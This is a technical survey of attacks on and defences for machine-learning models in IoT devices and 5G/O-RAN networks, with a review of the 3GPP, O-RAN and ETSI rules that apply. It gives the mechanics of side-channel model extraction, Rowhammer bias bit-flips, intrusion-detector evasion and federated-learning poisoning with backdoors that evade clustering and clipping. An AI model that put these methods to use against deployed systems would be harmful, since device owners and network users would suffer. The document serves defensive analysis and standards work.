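Newer IoT devices often run larger models on a dedicated accelerator. Kurian and colleagues attacked one of these, Google's Edge TPU, whose internal design Google has not published. A layer can have 5,530 configurations. Working one layer at a time, the researchers ran candidate layers on the same equipment, recorded their emissions and looked for the recording that best matched the victim's. Across 18 real models, they recovered 99.91% of the settings, such as layer type, filter size and number of nodes. Most errors were small, such as finding 963 nodes instead of 965 in one layer of an image classifier. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 63 layers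 would take about eight days.

Kurian and colleagues' technique recovered a model's structure with 99.91% accuracy, but it extracted none of the weights, which hold what the model has learned. SciTechDaily misread the figure as the accuracy of the whole recreated model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker can load other models onto the device. If the target model's layers branch and rejoin, the attacker has to guess some of the connections or find a way to set that model's weights to zero.

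An attacker who knows only a model's structure can train a similar model on other data and use it to prepare evasion attacks. The newest attack on stored weights also needs only the structure.

Side channels can expose the user's inputs as well as the maker's model. Batina and colleagues recovered the input to a known network from a single measurement, provided that its first hidden layer had at least 40 neurons. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU for the same purpose. They note that inputs to such devices can include biometric features and medical images.

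Batina and colleagues propose several software defences. Shuffling computes the neurons of a layer in a new random order each time. Masking mixes every value with a random number so that the emission no longer depends on the secret. Constant-time code takes equally long for every input. They warn of huge overheads but did not measure them. We can estimate from their timings that a sigmoid that always took as long as its slowest run would be 17% slower on average, and a ReLU padded to the same length would be 37 times slower.

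For the Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations and varying the order of layers, which would disrupt the match with the recordings. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) addresses retrofitting these chips with side-channel protection.

### Damaging the model in memory

An attacker who only wants the model to fail can change a few of its stored bits. The usual method is Rowhammer, which works on DRAM, the main memory of computers and larger devices. A program activates the same rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program doesn't need permission to write to the neighbouring rows.

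Early attacks depended on choosing the right bits to flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) ranks the bits in each layer by gradient, tries flipping the highest-ranked ones, keeps the flip that raises the model's error most across all layers, and repeats. *DeepHammer* (2020) adapted the search to real hardware, where only some bits can flip, each in only one direction. Both require the attacker to know the model's weights.

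*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the model's parameters. The attack exploits quantisation, the practice of storing most parameters as 8-bit integers to save memory. Quantised models keep a few parameters in a longer format. In image classifiers these are the biases, constants that the model adds to its weighted sums, and they are often 32-bit integers. Researchers had regarded quantisation as a protection because flipping one bit can't change an 8-bit integer much, but it can change a 32-bit integer far more.

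Flipping a bit in a bias can do far more damage than flipping one in a weight. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128. The model multiplies the weight by an 8-bit input, so the flip changes the running total by a few tens of thousands at most. Flipping bit 30 of a bias changes the same total by about a billion, whatever the input. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a single random bit flip in the biases reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median reduction for a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero.

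Abumandour and colleagues therefore target the biases as a group and accept a flip in any of their bits. The attacker must know the model's structure to work out where the biases will be in memory, but doesn't need its weights, gradients or any test data. When the researchers could place flips freely, they reduced ten models to chance accuracy (the score for always giving the most common answer) in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. Three of the models were small enough for many IoT devices: a spoken-command recogniser with 22,600 parameters and two image models with 77,700 and 211,000.

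Because the attack does not need to flip one particular bit, it is also practical on good memory chips, where few cells can flip. The researchers simulated a chip with one flippable bit in 100 million and an attacker who had searched one gibibyte of it. The attacker had a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one particular bit, but a 94.8% or higher chance of being able to flip at least one bias bit. Three earlier attacks never succeeded on such chips, while the new one succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

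Retraining does not stop the attack, because it changes the values of the biases but not their size or format. Abumandour and colleagues retrained six image and audio models for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four of the models fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two dropped from over 94% to 16.4% and 24.6% on average.

The test on real hardware used an Intel PC with current software and built-in protection against Rowhammer. The median attack reduced four language models to chance accuracy and four of the six smaller models to near chance. However, a PC differs considerably from a smart plug, and the attacker's program had to run on the same processor as the model. This could happen on gateways and edge computers that run software from several companies. A battery-powered sensor usually runs a single program and keeps its model in flash memory or SRAM,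 where Rowhammer does not work.

Abumandour and colleagues tried two defences. Range restriction, which limits the model's intermediate values to their normal range, made no difference because 8-bit arithmetic already cuts them off at nearly the same points. A shadow model, which checks the main model's answers, flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but could not restore the correct answers. A device could respond to a flag by reloading the model from storage, which would undo the damage until the next attack.

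A checksum over only the biases might work as well with less overhead. In the six smaller models, the 8-bit weights hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so less than a tenth of the bits would need frequent checking. An attacker who knew the weights could still attack them with one of the older methods, because the checksum would not cover them.

### Deceiving a camera or an intrusion detector

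Attackers who cannot reach a model's memory can change what the model senses. With a camera at a loading door, they have to change the scene itself, for example with a sticker or a printed pattern. The pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, so many of the faint pixel changes that work in a laboratory fail here. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists rotating and shifting the image among the attacks testers can try without knowing the model. A maker can run such tests cheaply before selling the camera. Where a mistake would be serious, adding a second type of sensor, such as a light barrier, means an attacker has to fool both sensors.

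There is more research on intrusion detectors on IoT gateways. The attacker controls an infected device and wants its malicious traffic to pass as normal. Many experiments directly alter the detector's input features, such as packet counts. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of each attack towards the average of harmless traffic. It then corrects impossible results, such as fractional packet counts or connections that retransmit more bytes than they send in total. Even so, the researchers caution that a real attacker may not be able to produce the resulting traffic.

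Suppose an infected camera floods a target with 600 packets a minute, while a normal camera sends 100. An experimenter can move the packet count halfway towards normal by changing 600 to 350 in a table of features, but a real attacker would have to cut the camera's flood by more than 40%. The longer gaps between packets would also change the connection's duration and data rate, perhaps in ways that look suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial IoT detectors, their analysis explains why experiments that edit features directly systematically overestimate what an attacker can do. However, an attacker with a large botnet could make up the lost volume by using more devices.

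Some attacks work on live traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes one by Tan and colleagues, which can alter only the packets that an infected device is about to send. One program predicts how the features of the connection will develop, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the next change from a fixed list. Against most of the classifiers tested, the attack evaded detection at least 64.2% of the time. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) develops a black-box attack for IoT networks that preserves the malicious traffic's function, and also presents a machine-learning filter that recognises the altered traffic.

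*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies the same idea of a second detector to an autoencoder, which learns to compress normal traffic and rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error raises the alarm. The researchers added two detectors that look for signs of manipulation in the gaps between packets. Both performed well on one set of IoT traffic, but the researchers tested them only against attacks using the fast gradient sign method. They did not test an attacker who knows about the added detectors and tries to evade those too.

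They also noticed that the attack weakened when they saved the altered traffic to a file and read it back in. Some published attacks may therefore depend on a precision that traffic loses on its way to the detector. Tests of the model alone would miss this, and *Security Testing of AI* expressly excludes testing a model together with the rest of its system.

Fixed rules work better for IoT devices than for laptops, because most IoT devices do only a few things. A thermostat, for example, may need to contact only two servers. If a gateway blocks every other destination, a hijacked thermostat can't flood them with traffic, even if the timing of that traffic looks normal. The learned detector then has to monitor only the connections that the rules allow.

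### Poisoning a model that many devices train

A single smart plug produces too little traffic to train a good detector, and its owner may not want to send a record of daily habits to a company. Federated learning addresses both problems by having participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their model updates. The server usually averages these updates, weighted by how much data each participant has, and sends the new model back for another round.

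Averaging updates lets any participant shift the result by any amount. If nine devices send an update of +1 for some parameter and one attacker sends −19, the sum is −10 and the mean is −1, so one device in ten has reversed the direction of learning. One defence is to use the median, the middle value, which stays at +1. Another is clipping, which reduces any update above a set size to that size. With a limit of 2, the attacker's −19 becomes −2, and the mean is (9 − 2)/10 = +0.7.

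These defences look less convincing when several attackers cooperate or when honest devices disagree. The next table works out four cases.

| Updates sent | Mean | Median | Mean after clipping to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest devices at +1, one attacker at −19 | −1 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Six honest devices at +1, four attackers at −19 | −7 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Nine honest devices at −3, −2, −1 and so on up to +5 | +1 | +1 | +0.44 |
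| The same nine, with four attackers at −3 | −0.23 | −1 | −0.31 |

Clipping limits what each attacker can do, but four attackers together still make the result negative. Clipping also shrinks honest updates. In the third case, which has no attacker, it more than halves the mean because three honest devices sent updates larger than 2.

The median withstands four extreme attackers as long as the honest devices agree. In the last case the honest devices disagree, and the attackers can pull the median from +1 to −1 by copying the lowest honest value, so none of their updates is an outlier. Such disagreement is normal in IoT systems, since a camera in a busy shop and one in an empty warehouse see different traffic. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that it does not come from one common distribution.

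A third rule, Krum, selects the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. In the last case of the table, where it would count seven neighbours, it would select −2. That update is honest but far from the honest average of +1, and Krum would select it only because the attackers' updates are close to it.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, showed how to attack a federated intrusion detector without controlling any of the participants that train it. In the system they studied, each home has a gateway that learns the normal traffic of its devices, and the gateways train a shared detector. The attacker infects only a device behind the gateway, such as a camera, and makes it mix a little malicious traffic into its normal traffic. The gateway treats the mixture as normal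 and trains on it. After some rounds of training, the shared detector accepts that kind of malicious traffic in every home.

This is probably the poisoning experiment in ETSI's telecom report, since the name, the subject and the result all match.

The experiments used traffic from 46 consumer devices and from the Mirai malware, which had infected five devices in a separate set. The attacker has to inject slowly, because the existing detector removes obvious attacks from the training data. On average, malicious traffic could reach 36.7% of the volume of normal traffic before the detector flagged it. In a simulation with 100 gateways, an injection rate of 35% in 20 of them was enough to make the final detector accept all the malicious samples. It still classified all the normal traffic correctly, so its users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

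That simulation had no defence against poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues then had the server sort the gateways' models into two clusters and discard the smaller one. This detected the attack at an injection rate of 30%. At 20%, with 25 of 100 gateways affected, the attack evaded the defence because the poisoned models were too similar to the clean ones, and the backdoor still worked completely after three rounds.

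Clipping updates to size 2 and adding random noise also failed to stop the backdoor, which worked completely after four rounds. The strongest noise reduced the detector's accuracy on normal traffic to 94.2%, so roughly one harmless sample in 17 would raise a false alarm, more than most households would tolerate.

The study is a simulation run on a server with traffic recorded in a smart home, an office and a laboratory. A company that runs such a service could add checks that the researchers did not try. The researchers suggest filtering the training data at the gateway, where the malicious traffic is still visible, because the server receives only thousands of parameters that the traffic has affected.

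Later attacks are designed to evade the server's defences. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) presents attacks that compute the most harmful update that will still pass the server's checks. The targeted systems use local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its data or update before sending it. Across three such systems and three datasets, the attacks either prevented training from converging or greatly reduced accuracy. The noise protects honest users, but it also makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

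*XFED* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on robust aggregation in which the attackers do not need to cooperate. If the result holds on IoT data, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates would miss the attack.

Defenders have made progress by reducing the weight of suspicious updates instead of discarding them. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) measures how far each update lies from the median and reduces its weight only if the distance is large, treating small differences as normal disagreement between devices. In tests with up to 40% attackers, three types of attack and three datasets, it stayed accurate where plain averaging fell almost to random guessing, and it beat other robust rules by up to 42 percentage points. However, an attacker who knows the rule could exploit its tolerance for small differences, because updates within that range keep their full weight.

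*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tries to combine such checks with encryption by auditing participants' encrypted updates. This is difficult because a server has trouble judging an update it cannot read. The evaluation compares the system with and without the audit at an attack rate of 50%, for both targeted and untargeted attacks, on devices with similar data and devices with different data.

Another option is to admit only devices that behave as intended. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (2021) recommends this, but found that the available proposals still needed lightweight cryptography before they could run on real IoT hardware. Admission control would make it harder for one attacker to join under many names, but it would do little against the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, in which every gateway is genuine and follows the rules.

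### What a small device can afford

The next table compares the main protections on the device. In remote attestation, a device sends a server signed proof of the software it is running, so the server can refuse a device whose software has been altered.

| Protection | What it hinders | What gets past it | Cost on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Copying the model from storage | Reading the decrypted copy; side channels | Decryption at each start, and memory for the result |
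| Signed updates | Installing a false model | Bits that flip after loading | One signature check per update |
| Remote attestation | Taking part with altered software | Genuine software that learns from false data | A protected key and some extra messages |
| Trusted execution environment | Access by other software on the device | Side channels, unless the maker guards against them too | Special hardware and often slower inference |
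| Shuffling and masking | Side channels | Reading an unprotected file | Random numbers and extra work in every inference |
| Second model as a check | Flipped bits | Inputs that fool both models | Memory and energy for the second model |

Measurements of the overhead that protections add are scarce, but a rough calculation shows which ones are likely to add little. The speech recogniser with 22,600 parameters occupies about 23 kilobytes at one byte per parameter. If a software checksum needs 50 processor cycles per byte, a plausible figure for a small chip, checking the whole model takes about 1.1 million cycles. That is about 13 milliseconds at 84 MHz, the speed of the Cortex-M3 in the side-channel experiments. Even a sensor can run this check at every start, and many could run it every few minutes.

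Protections that add work to every inference are harder to justify. Suppose inference uses 40% of a sensor's energy and the battery lasts five years. A check that runs a second model of the same size raises total energy use by 40% and cuts battery life to about three and a half years. A smaller checking model uses less energy but misses more attacks. Masking also adds work to every inference, and it needs a good source of random numbers, which Batina and colleagues describe as very expensive on a small chip.

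Robust aggregation adds almost no work for the devices, because the server does the extra calculation. The gateway filters the training data, and it usually has mains power. These are good reasons to put the defence against poisoning on the server and gateway rather than on the sensors.

ETSI's guidance covers only some of these attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), a survey that ETSI's Securing AI group produced after it became a Technical Committee, has chapters on poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and data extraction. It has no headings on side channels, hardware faults or federated learning.

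A maker's choice of keys matters as much as the choice of hardware. If every camera holds the same secret key, an attacker who extracts it from one camera can pose as any of them and, for example, send false training updates. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage to the camera the attacker opened. This adds slightly to the manufacturing cost but does not reduce battery life. Separate keys do not keep the model secret, though, because all the cameras run the same model and an attacker can extract it from any one of them.

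## How do mobile-network specifications protect models and their data?

A phone has an advantage over a cheap camera or sensor because its SIM card holds a secret key that the operator also holds. The phone and the operator can derive new keys from it whenever they need them. ETSI's telecom report uses such keys in its designs for sending a model to a phone, but these designs are not binding. 3GPP sets the binding rules, and its rules on sharing models apply to functions inside the core network, not to phones.

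### Three routes to a phone

In the control-plane design, an application server forwards the model to the core over a secure channel that the two set up in advance. The core and the phone derive a key for the model from the keys that already protect their signalling. The core uses the new key to encrypt the model and protect it against tampering and replay, then sends it through the radio network. The phone checks that the model has not been tampered with or replayed and decrypts it, and the core reports the successful transfer to the server.

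The operator controls the whole route, but the model's owner has to trust the operator, because the core receives the model before encrypting it for the phone. The other drawback is that large models need many signalling messages. ETSI gives no size limit. As a rough estimate, if each message could carry 9,000 bytes and each parameter took one byte, a speech recogniser with 22,600 parameters would fit into three messages. An image classifier with 11.7 million parameters would need 1,300, and sending it to 100,000 phones would add 130 million signalling messages.

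The user-plane design begins with a request for a key that incorporates information about the environment or context in which the phone may use the model. If that information were the identity of a network, for example, a phone on another network would derive a different key and could not open the file. The sender protects the model with the key and sends it over the phone's ordinary data connection, where 12-megabyte files are common. ETSI's sequence ends after the phone verifies and opens the file. It does not include a report of success, so the sender would need another way to learn which phones still run an old version.

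In the hybrid design, the phone and the core derive the key through the control plane. ETSI names AKMA (Authentication and Key Management for Applications) as one method. When a phone logs on to the network, the phone and the core each compute the same key, and from it they can derive a separate key for an application server. The core gives that separate key to the server, which uses it to protect the model and sends the model over the user plane. Confirmation of the transfer returns over the control plane.

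| | Control plane | User plane | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for large models | Little | Ample | Ample |
| Source of the key | The existing signalling keys | The application's own arrangement, if it encrypts end to end | A method that runs through the control plane |
| Who controls the keys | The operator | The sender, if it encrypts end to end | Home operator, serving operator and model owner together |
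| Operator's influence | Can inspect or refuse the model | Cannot inspect or control an encrypted model | Can refuse a key to the sender |
| Report of success | Yes | No | Yes |

The hybrid looks like the best choice for most models, since an operator can stop a suspicious sender without looking inside the file. It helps less when the owner wants to hide the model from the operator, because a core network that derives the key could also decrypt the model. In all three designs, the phone verifies that the model arrived unaltered, but none tests how the model behaves, so a model sent with a backdoor would pass the check.

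### What 3GPP studied and what became binding

3GPP's security group, SA3, usually begins with a study that lists "key issues", each with threats and possible requirements, then compares solutions and draws conclusions. Vendors have nothing to conform to until the group writes the result into a specification. The main specification for 5G security is 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), whose Annex X covers network automation, including the NWDAF.

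3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023) examined six issues, three of which led to no rules. The other three led to rules in Annex X through 3GPP's *living CR for eNA*, a running change request that collected the amendments.

One of the dropped issues dealt with core functions that misbehave. 3GPP reasoned that these functions trust one another because each has proved its identity, and that a faulty configuration or corrupt data invalidates this trust. It proposed that the network should be able to detect anomalous functions from data it collects from them, though 3GPP would not specify the detection method. Two solutions described how to gather the necessary logs, but the study concluded, without giving a reason, that no binding work would follow.

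Another dropped issue was the detection of cyberattacks. The NWDAF already checks for signs such as unexpected locations, and the proposed solution would have added malformed messages, unrecognised operations and repeated authentication failures. According to the study's evaluation, the proposal came without evidence of its accuracy, and a false alarm could lead an administrator to make the network less secure. These are good reasons not to act automatically on such alarms, but weaker reasons not to collect the data.

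The last of the three concerned sensitive data in the NWDAF's detection of applications. The only proposed solution would have let an application's provider list user data that the NWDAF should not receive, but SA3 did not adopt it for that release.

3GPP's study of the radio network, TR 33.877, listed poisoning as a separate issue. Ericsson's *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022) proposed it in October 2022, before 3GPP's radio group had finished specifying its AI framework. 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), the November 2022 draft, included the issue but no solutions. 3GPP put the study under change control, the status of an approved document, in June 2023. The November draft is too early to show whether a requirement followed.

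TR 33.898 deals with AI services that run over 5G. In *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, Sarikaya and Schott (2025) describe it as a study of one issue, the information the core gives an application to help it train or run a model. This information can include packet delays, users' locations and a list of phones that could take part in federated learning. The solution they describe reuses OAuth 2.0, a common web standard for access tokens, and adds privacy profiles that determine what the core may reveal about each phone. Their text is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in November 2025, so it has no authority over 3GPP.

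Sarikaya and Schott expect the 6G radio interface to build on current uses of AI in 5G radio, and they call for a problem statement on AI services in mobile networks. They also discuss transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a stored model to a related task. This requires less training data, but a backdoor in the stored model could persist in models adapted from it.

In Release 19, the current set of 5G specifications, TS 33.501 has rules for models that locate phones and for federated learning with outside companies. SA3 has also begun to study the security of 3GPP's AI enablement service, which helps application providers use AI functions. As of August 2025, the study's draft listed two issues but no solutions (3GPP, 2025).

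| Study | Issue | Outcome | Left to vendors and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network automation (TR 33.738) | Data and analytics exchanged between operators | Requirement | How to anonymise or restrict them |
| Network automation | Authorisation in federated-learning groups | Requirement | Finer checks by the participants |
| Network automation | Storage and sharing of models | Requirement | Encryption method, key distribution and download |
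| Network automation | Core functions that misbehave | Dropped | Detection as a whole |
| Network automation | Sensitive data in application detection | Dropped for Release 18 | Which data to withhold |
| Network automation | Detection of cyberattacks | Dropped | Detection as a whole |
| Radio network (TR 33.877) | Poisoned data | Open in the draft of November 2022 | Not settled in the draft |
| AI services over 5G (TR 33.898) | Information that the core gives to applications | Solution reuses existing authorisation, according to Sarikaya and Schott | Local policies on what to reveal |
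| AI enablement service | Authorisation of federated-learning members | Open in August 2025 | Not yet settled |
| AI enablement service | Secure access to models | Open in August 2025 | Not yet settled |

### How data reaches the NWDAF

3GPP requires all core functions to support mutually authenticated TLS, a version of the protocol that secures websites. Each side proves its identity with a certificate, and TLS encrypts the data and detects any tampering. An operator may omit TLS inside its own network if it secures the connections another way. A function requesting data also needs an access token from the Network Repository Function (NRF), the core's directory of functions.

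Several functions often want the same data, so a coordination function can collect it once for all of them. However, it might request data for a function that has no right to it. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*, the Release 18 text of the same specification, addresses this by having the coordination function attach to its request a signed statement of identity from the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) that wants the data. The Network Repository Function (NRF) checks that both are authorized to receive the data and issues an access token that names both. An NRF from Release 16 or earlier checks only the NWDAF, so in networks that use one, the function supplying the data must itself check that the coordination function is authorized.

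When subscribers roam, their home operator and the visited operator may exchange analytics. The NWDAF that handles requests from other operators checks which analytics each one may receive, then applies its own operator's policy on anonymising or restricting them. Because 3GPP leaves the method to implementers, an operator could conform by releasing only totals for each city, or by merely removing names from location records. The network-automation study also described secure multi-party computation, which lets operators compute a joint result without revealing their raw data, but did not adopt it in its conclusions.

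The specifications require an operator to get a user's consent to train a phone-locating model on data from the user's phone, or to monitor the model's performance, where regional regulation or the operator's policy demands it. Using the trained model to locate the phone is subject only to the existing location-privacy settings.

### Who may fetch a stored model

A trained model is usually a vendor's property, and the operator's network may contain equipment from several vendors. 3GPP found that existing tokens controlled access to a service or operation and might not be precise enough to control access to a single model. It also considered that the repository where the NWDAF stores models could not be fully trusted.

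Suppose that vendor A supplies a function that trains a congestion model, and vendor B supplies a function that needs one. The procedure in TS 33.501 then works as follows:

1. A's function registers with the NRF and lists the vendors that may retrieve its congestion models. B's function registers under its own vendor's identifier.
2. A's function puts the model in the repository in encrypted form. Encryption is unnecessary only if the function and the repository belong to the same system, vendor and security domain.
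3. B's function requests a token for congestion analytics. The NRF issues it only if B is on A's list.
4. B's function presents the token to A's function, which verifies it, chooses a model and has the repository add B's function to the list for that model.
5. B's function obtains a second token, this time for the repository. The repository verifies the token, checks its own list and returns the model's address. B's function downloads the model and decrypts it.

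An extra check applies if B's function also trains models and could pass A's model on. The NRF then checks that every vendor on B's list is also on A's. If A allows B and C but B allows B, C and D, the NRF refuses the token, because D might otherwise get A's model through B without A's permission.

These rules specify permission precisely, but 3GPP leaves the encryption method to the vendor and does not specify how B gets the key. Two conforming products could therefore be unable to share a model until their makers agree on a method. The sentence on encrypted storage is also weakly worded, because it uses "is" and 3GPP's drafting conventions reserve "shall" for requirements. Engineers may well treat it as a requirement, as they do other steps of a procedure, but the next sentence makes encryption depend on the trust arrangements between the operator and its vendors.

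A's function also cannot itself verify which vendor made B's function, and relies on the NRF for this. Anyone who managed to register a function under B's identifier could obtain the models meant for B.

### Who may join a federated-learning group

In the 5G core, one NWDAF acts as the federated-learning server and others as its clients. 3GPP saw a risk that an unauthorised server could use up a client's computing capacity or infer details of its training data from the updates, and that an unauthorised client could damage the shared model or obtain a copy of it.

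The resulting rules are much stricter for the server. For each type of analytics, a client registers the vendors whose servers it will work with. Before including a client, the server must request a token from the NRF, which checks that it has registered as a server and that its vendor is on the client's list. The client verifies the token before training starts.

The client needs no token of its own. 3GPP calls its authorisation "implicit" because the client can join only when the server selects it. The server can therefore exclude a suspect client, but the registration data gives little basis for suspicion. It lists the client's vendor, role and supported analytics, none of which would reveal that an attacker controls the client.

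Release 19 lets application functions, including those of outside companies, join in training through vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different data about the same users. An operator might know where people's phones go, while a video company knows what those people watch. The two can train a model on both kinds of data without sharing their records.

An outside company takes part in vertical federated learning through the Network Exposure Function, the core's gateway to outside applications. If the company is a client, the gateway verifies the server's token and compares its details with those in the request. The company then decides by its own policy whether to accept. If the company is the server, the gateway checks whether the company may look for clients, then requests a token for it. The gateway must not reveal the identifiers of core functions to outsiders, and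 it can replace internal subscriber identities with external ones. However, the NRF's check of the vendor lists is optional in vertical federated learning, so this scheme has a weaker membership check than the one for the operator's own NWDAFs.

### O-RAN's security group

The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which maintains the O-RAN design, has a security group called Working Group 11 (WG11). In 2020, WG11 decided to assume a zero-trust environment, in which no component gets access merely because it is inside the network. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) presents this as protection against sophisticated insiders and reports that successful attacks on telecom companies by insiders working for states increased in 2024.

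The O-RAN ALLIANCE's WG11 publishes its threat study and its requirements separately. The threat study, *O-RAN.WG11.TR.Threat-Modeling.O-R004-v05.00* (2025), is a Technical Report that devotes about ten pages to threats against AI and machine-learning systems. The alliance lists the specification of requirements to protect AI and machine learning as a highlight of WG11's work in 2024.

In 2025, ETSI and ATIS, a North American standards body, published the O-RAN ALLIANCE's four main security documents, which the alliance calls a milestone (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). ETSI's Mobile Standards Group, not its Securing AI group, approved the ETSI editions. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) reproduces version 3 of the threat study, although the alliance reached version 5 in the same year. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces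 version 9.1 of the requirements "as is", without a warranty of accuracy. A buyer who wants the AI requirements in a contract should therefore name the exact version that contains them.

Tighter permissions would not stop a rogue cell's false reports. In 2023, the *Open RAN Security Report* from the Quad partnership (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) still listed AI poisoning as an open challenge.

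The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025), a research report that sets no requirements, examines homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on data without decrypting it. This would prevent a server from reading participants' contributions, but it would also make a dishonest participant's contribution harder to check.

### A poisoned update from an authorised function

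Suppose an operator has ten NWDAFs training a shared model to flag hijacked phones. An attacker controls one of them, perhaps through a tampered software update, and wants the model to ignore the phones in a botnet. The server requests a token for this client and gets it, because the server's vendor is on the client's list. The client accepts the token, trains on records that label the botnet's phones as normal, and returns its update over TLS. TLS verifies that the update came from this client and that nobody changed it on the way, but the server still averages the poisoned update with updates from the nine uncompromised clients.

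| Rule | Attacker without credentials | Attacker who controls an authorised function |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually authenticated TLS | Cannot pose as a core function or alter messages unnoticed | Has a valid certificate |
| Access tokens | Cannot request data, models or training | Answers a request that carries a valid token |
| Vendor lists | Cannot obtain a model or act as a server | Belongs to an accepted vendor |
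| Encrypted storage | Cannot read a stolen model file | Receives the key if it may use the model |
| Selection by the server | Cannot join the group | Looks like any other client |

Annex X has no rule for detecting a dishonest client. 3GPP does not require the server to compare updates, limit their size or test the shared model before using it. A careful vendor will add such checks, because plain averaging lets one extreme update outweigh nine honest ones, but a vendor can omit them and still conform to the specification.

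The rules also don't help if the dishonest function supplies data instead of updates. A core function that tracks phones could answer a valid request over a secure connection by reporting movements that never happened. Tokens limit who may receive data, so an attacker who only wants to plant false data doesn't need to bypass them.

The vendor lists and encryption of stored models help protect the owner from theft, but they do not protect the recipient from a bad model. If A's congestion model contained a backdoor, B's function would still pass every check, decrypt the model correctly and run it.

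The rules are more useful after an attack. Authenticated connections tie each update to one function, so an operator who finds the shared model faulty could trace the fault to a client if someone kept the updates, though Annex X does not require this.

SA3's dropped proposal on misbehaving functions would probably not have caught this client either. The signs it listed were fairly crude, such as failed access attempts, unusually high resource use and floods of messages. A client that returns one well-formed update each round shows none of them.

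SA3 had some reason not to prescribe a detection method. Teppo (2024), a security architect at Ericsson, argued in the presentation *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* that traditional controls address only some of the threats specific to AI. Against poisoning, he suggested cleaning the training data and monitoring its distribution, but added that the suitability of these methods needs more study. The experiments on IoT detectors support his caution, since patient attackers got past clustering and clipping.

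A specification could still require certain capabilities without choosing an algorithm. 3GPP could require the server to store each client's updates for a fixed period, exclude a client on the operator's command, and restore an earlier version of the model. The stored updates would take up space and give attackers a new target for inferring the training data, so they would need the same encryption and access control as the models. With these capabilities, an operator who discovered the botnet could remove the bad client and retrain from a version that predates the attack.

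## What is ETSI's Securing AI group and what has it produced?

ETSI's Securing AI group has worked since 2019 on problems that 3GPP leaves to vendors, such as how a network should detect a poisoned model or a malicious training client. It writes for every industry that uses AI, so its documents apply to cameras and electricity meters as well as mobile networks. The group began as an Industry Specification Group (ISG SAI) and became a Technical Committee (TC SAI) in December 2023.

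### From industry group to committee

ISG SAI held its first meeting on 23 October 2019. That December, in a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force, ETSI (2019) explained that the group was needed because there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI. The group had agreed to write a threat ontology (a structured vocabulary of threats), a report on the supply chain of training data, and guidelines for security testing. It was also discussing a problem statement, and a report on mitigation strategies followed. The testing guidelines took the longest. *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, by the committee's chair (Cadzow, 2024), still listed them as a draft more than four years later.

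An ISG publishes Group Reports and Group Specifications, which represent only its participants' views. The cover of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), an ISG report, carries a notice that the report does not necessarily represent the views of all ETSI members. A Technical Committee can produce Technical Reports, Technical Specifications and European Standards.

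ETSI (2023) said it had converted the group into a committee so that it could contribute directly to standardisation requests, in which the European Commission asks recognised bodies to write standards in support of EU law, and named the AI Act as a possible subject. In May 2025, however, Cadzow (2025) reported in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had not been invited to work on the AI Act request. The new status has still been useful, because the committee has since turned its specification of baseline security requirements into a European Standard, EN 304 223, according to ETSI.

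The conversion also changed who can take part. Organisations outside ETSI can generally join an ISG by signing an agreement, while a Technical Committee is for ETSI members. ETSI has more than 900 members, including companies, universities and public authorities, so the committee can still draw on a wide range of expertise. But a small IoT company outside ETSI that wants to influence a text now has to join or persuade a member to speak for it.

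### The committee's remit

The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, divides the field into four areas:

- **Securing AI from attack**, for example protecting the intrusion detector on a gateway from poisoning.
- **Mitigating against AI**, where attackers use AI themselves, perhaps to search for weak devices faster.
- **Using AI for security**, as when a model spots hijacked phones.
- **Societal security and safety**, which covers the responsible use of AI.

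The 2019 letter named only the first three. Even with the fourth, the committee leaves ethics out of its requirements. Under ETSI's guide to writing standards, a requirement should be unambiguous and testable, and Cadzow doubts anyone could write an ethical requirement that is both.

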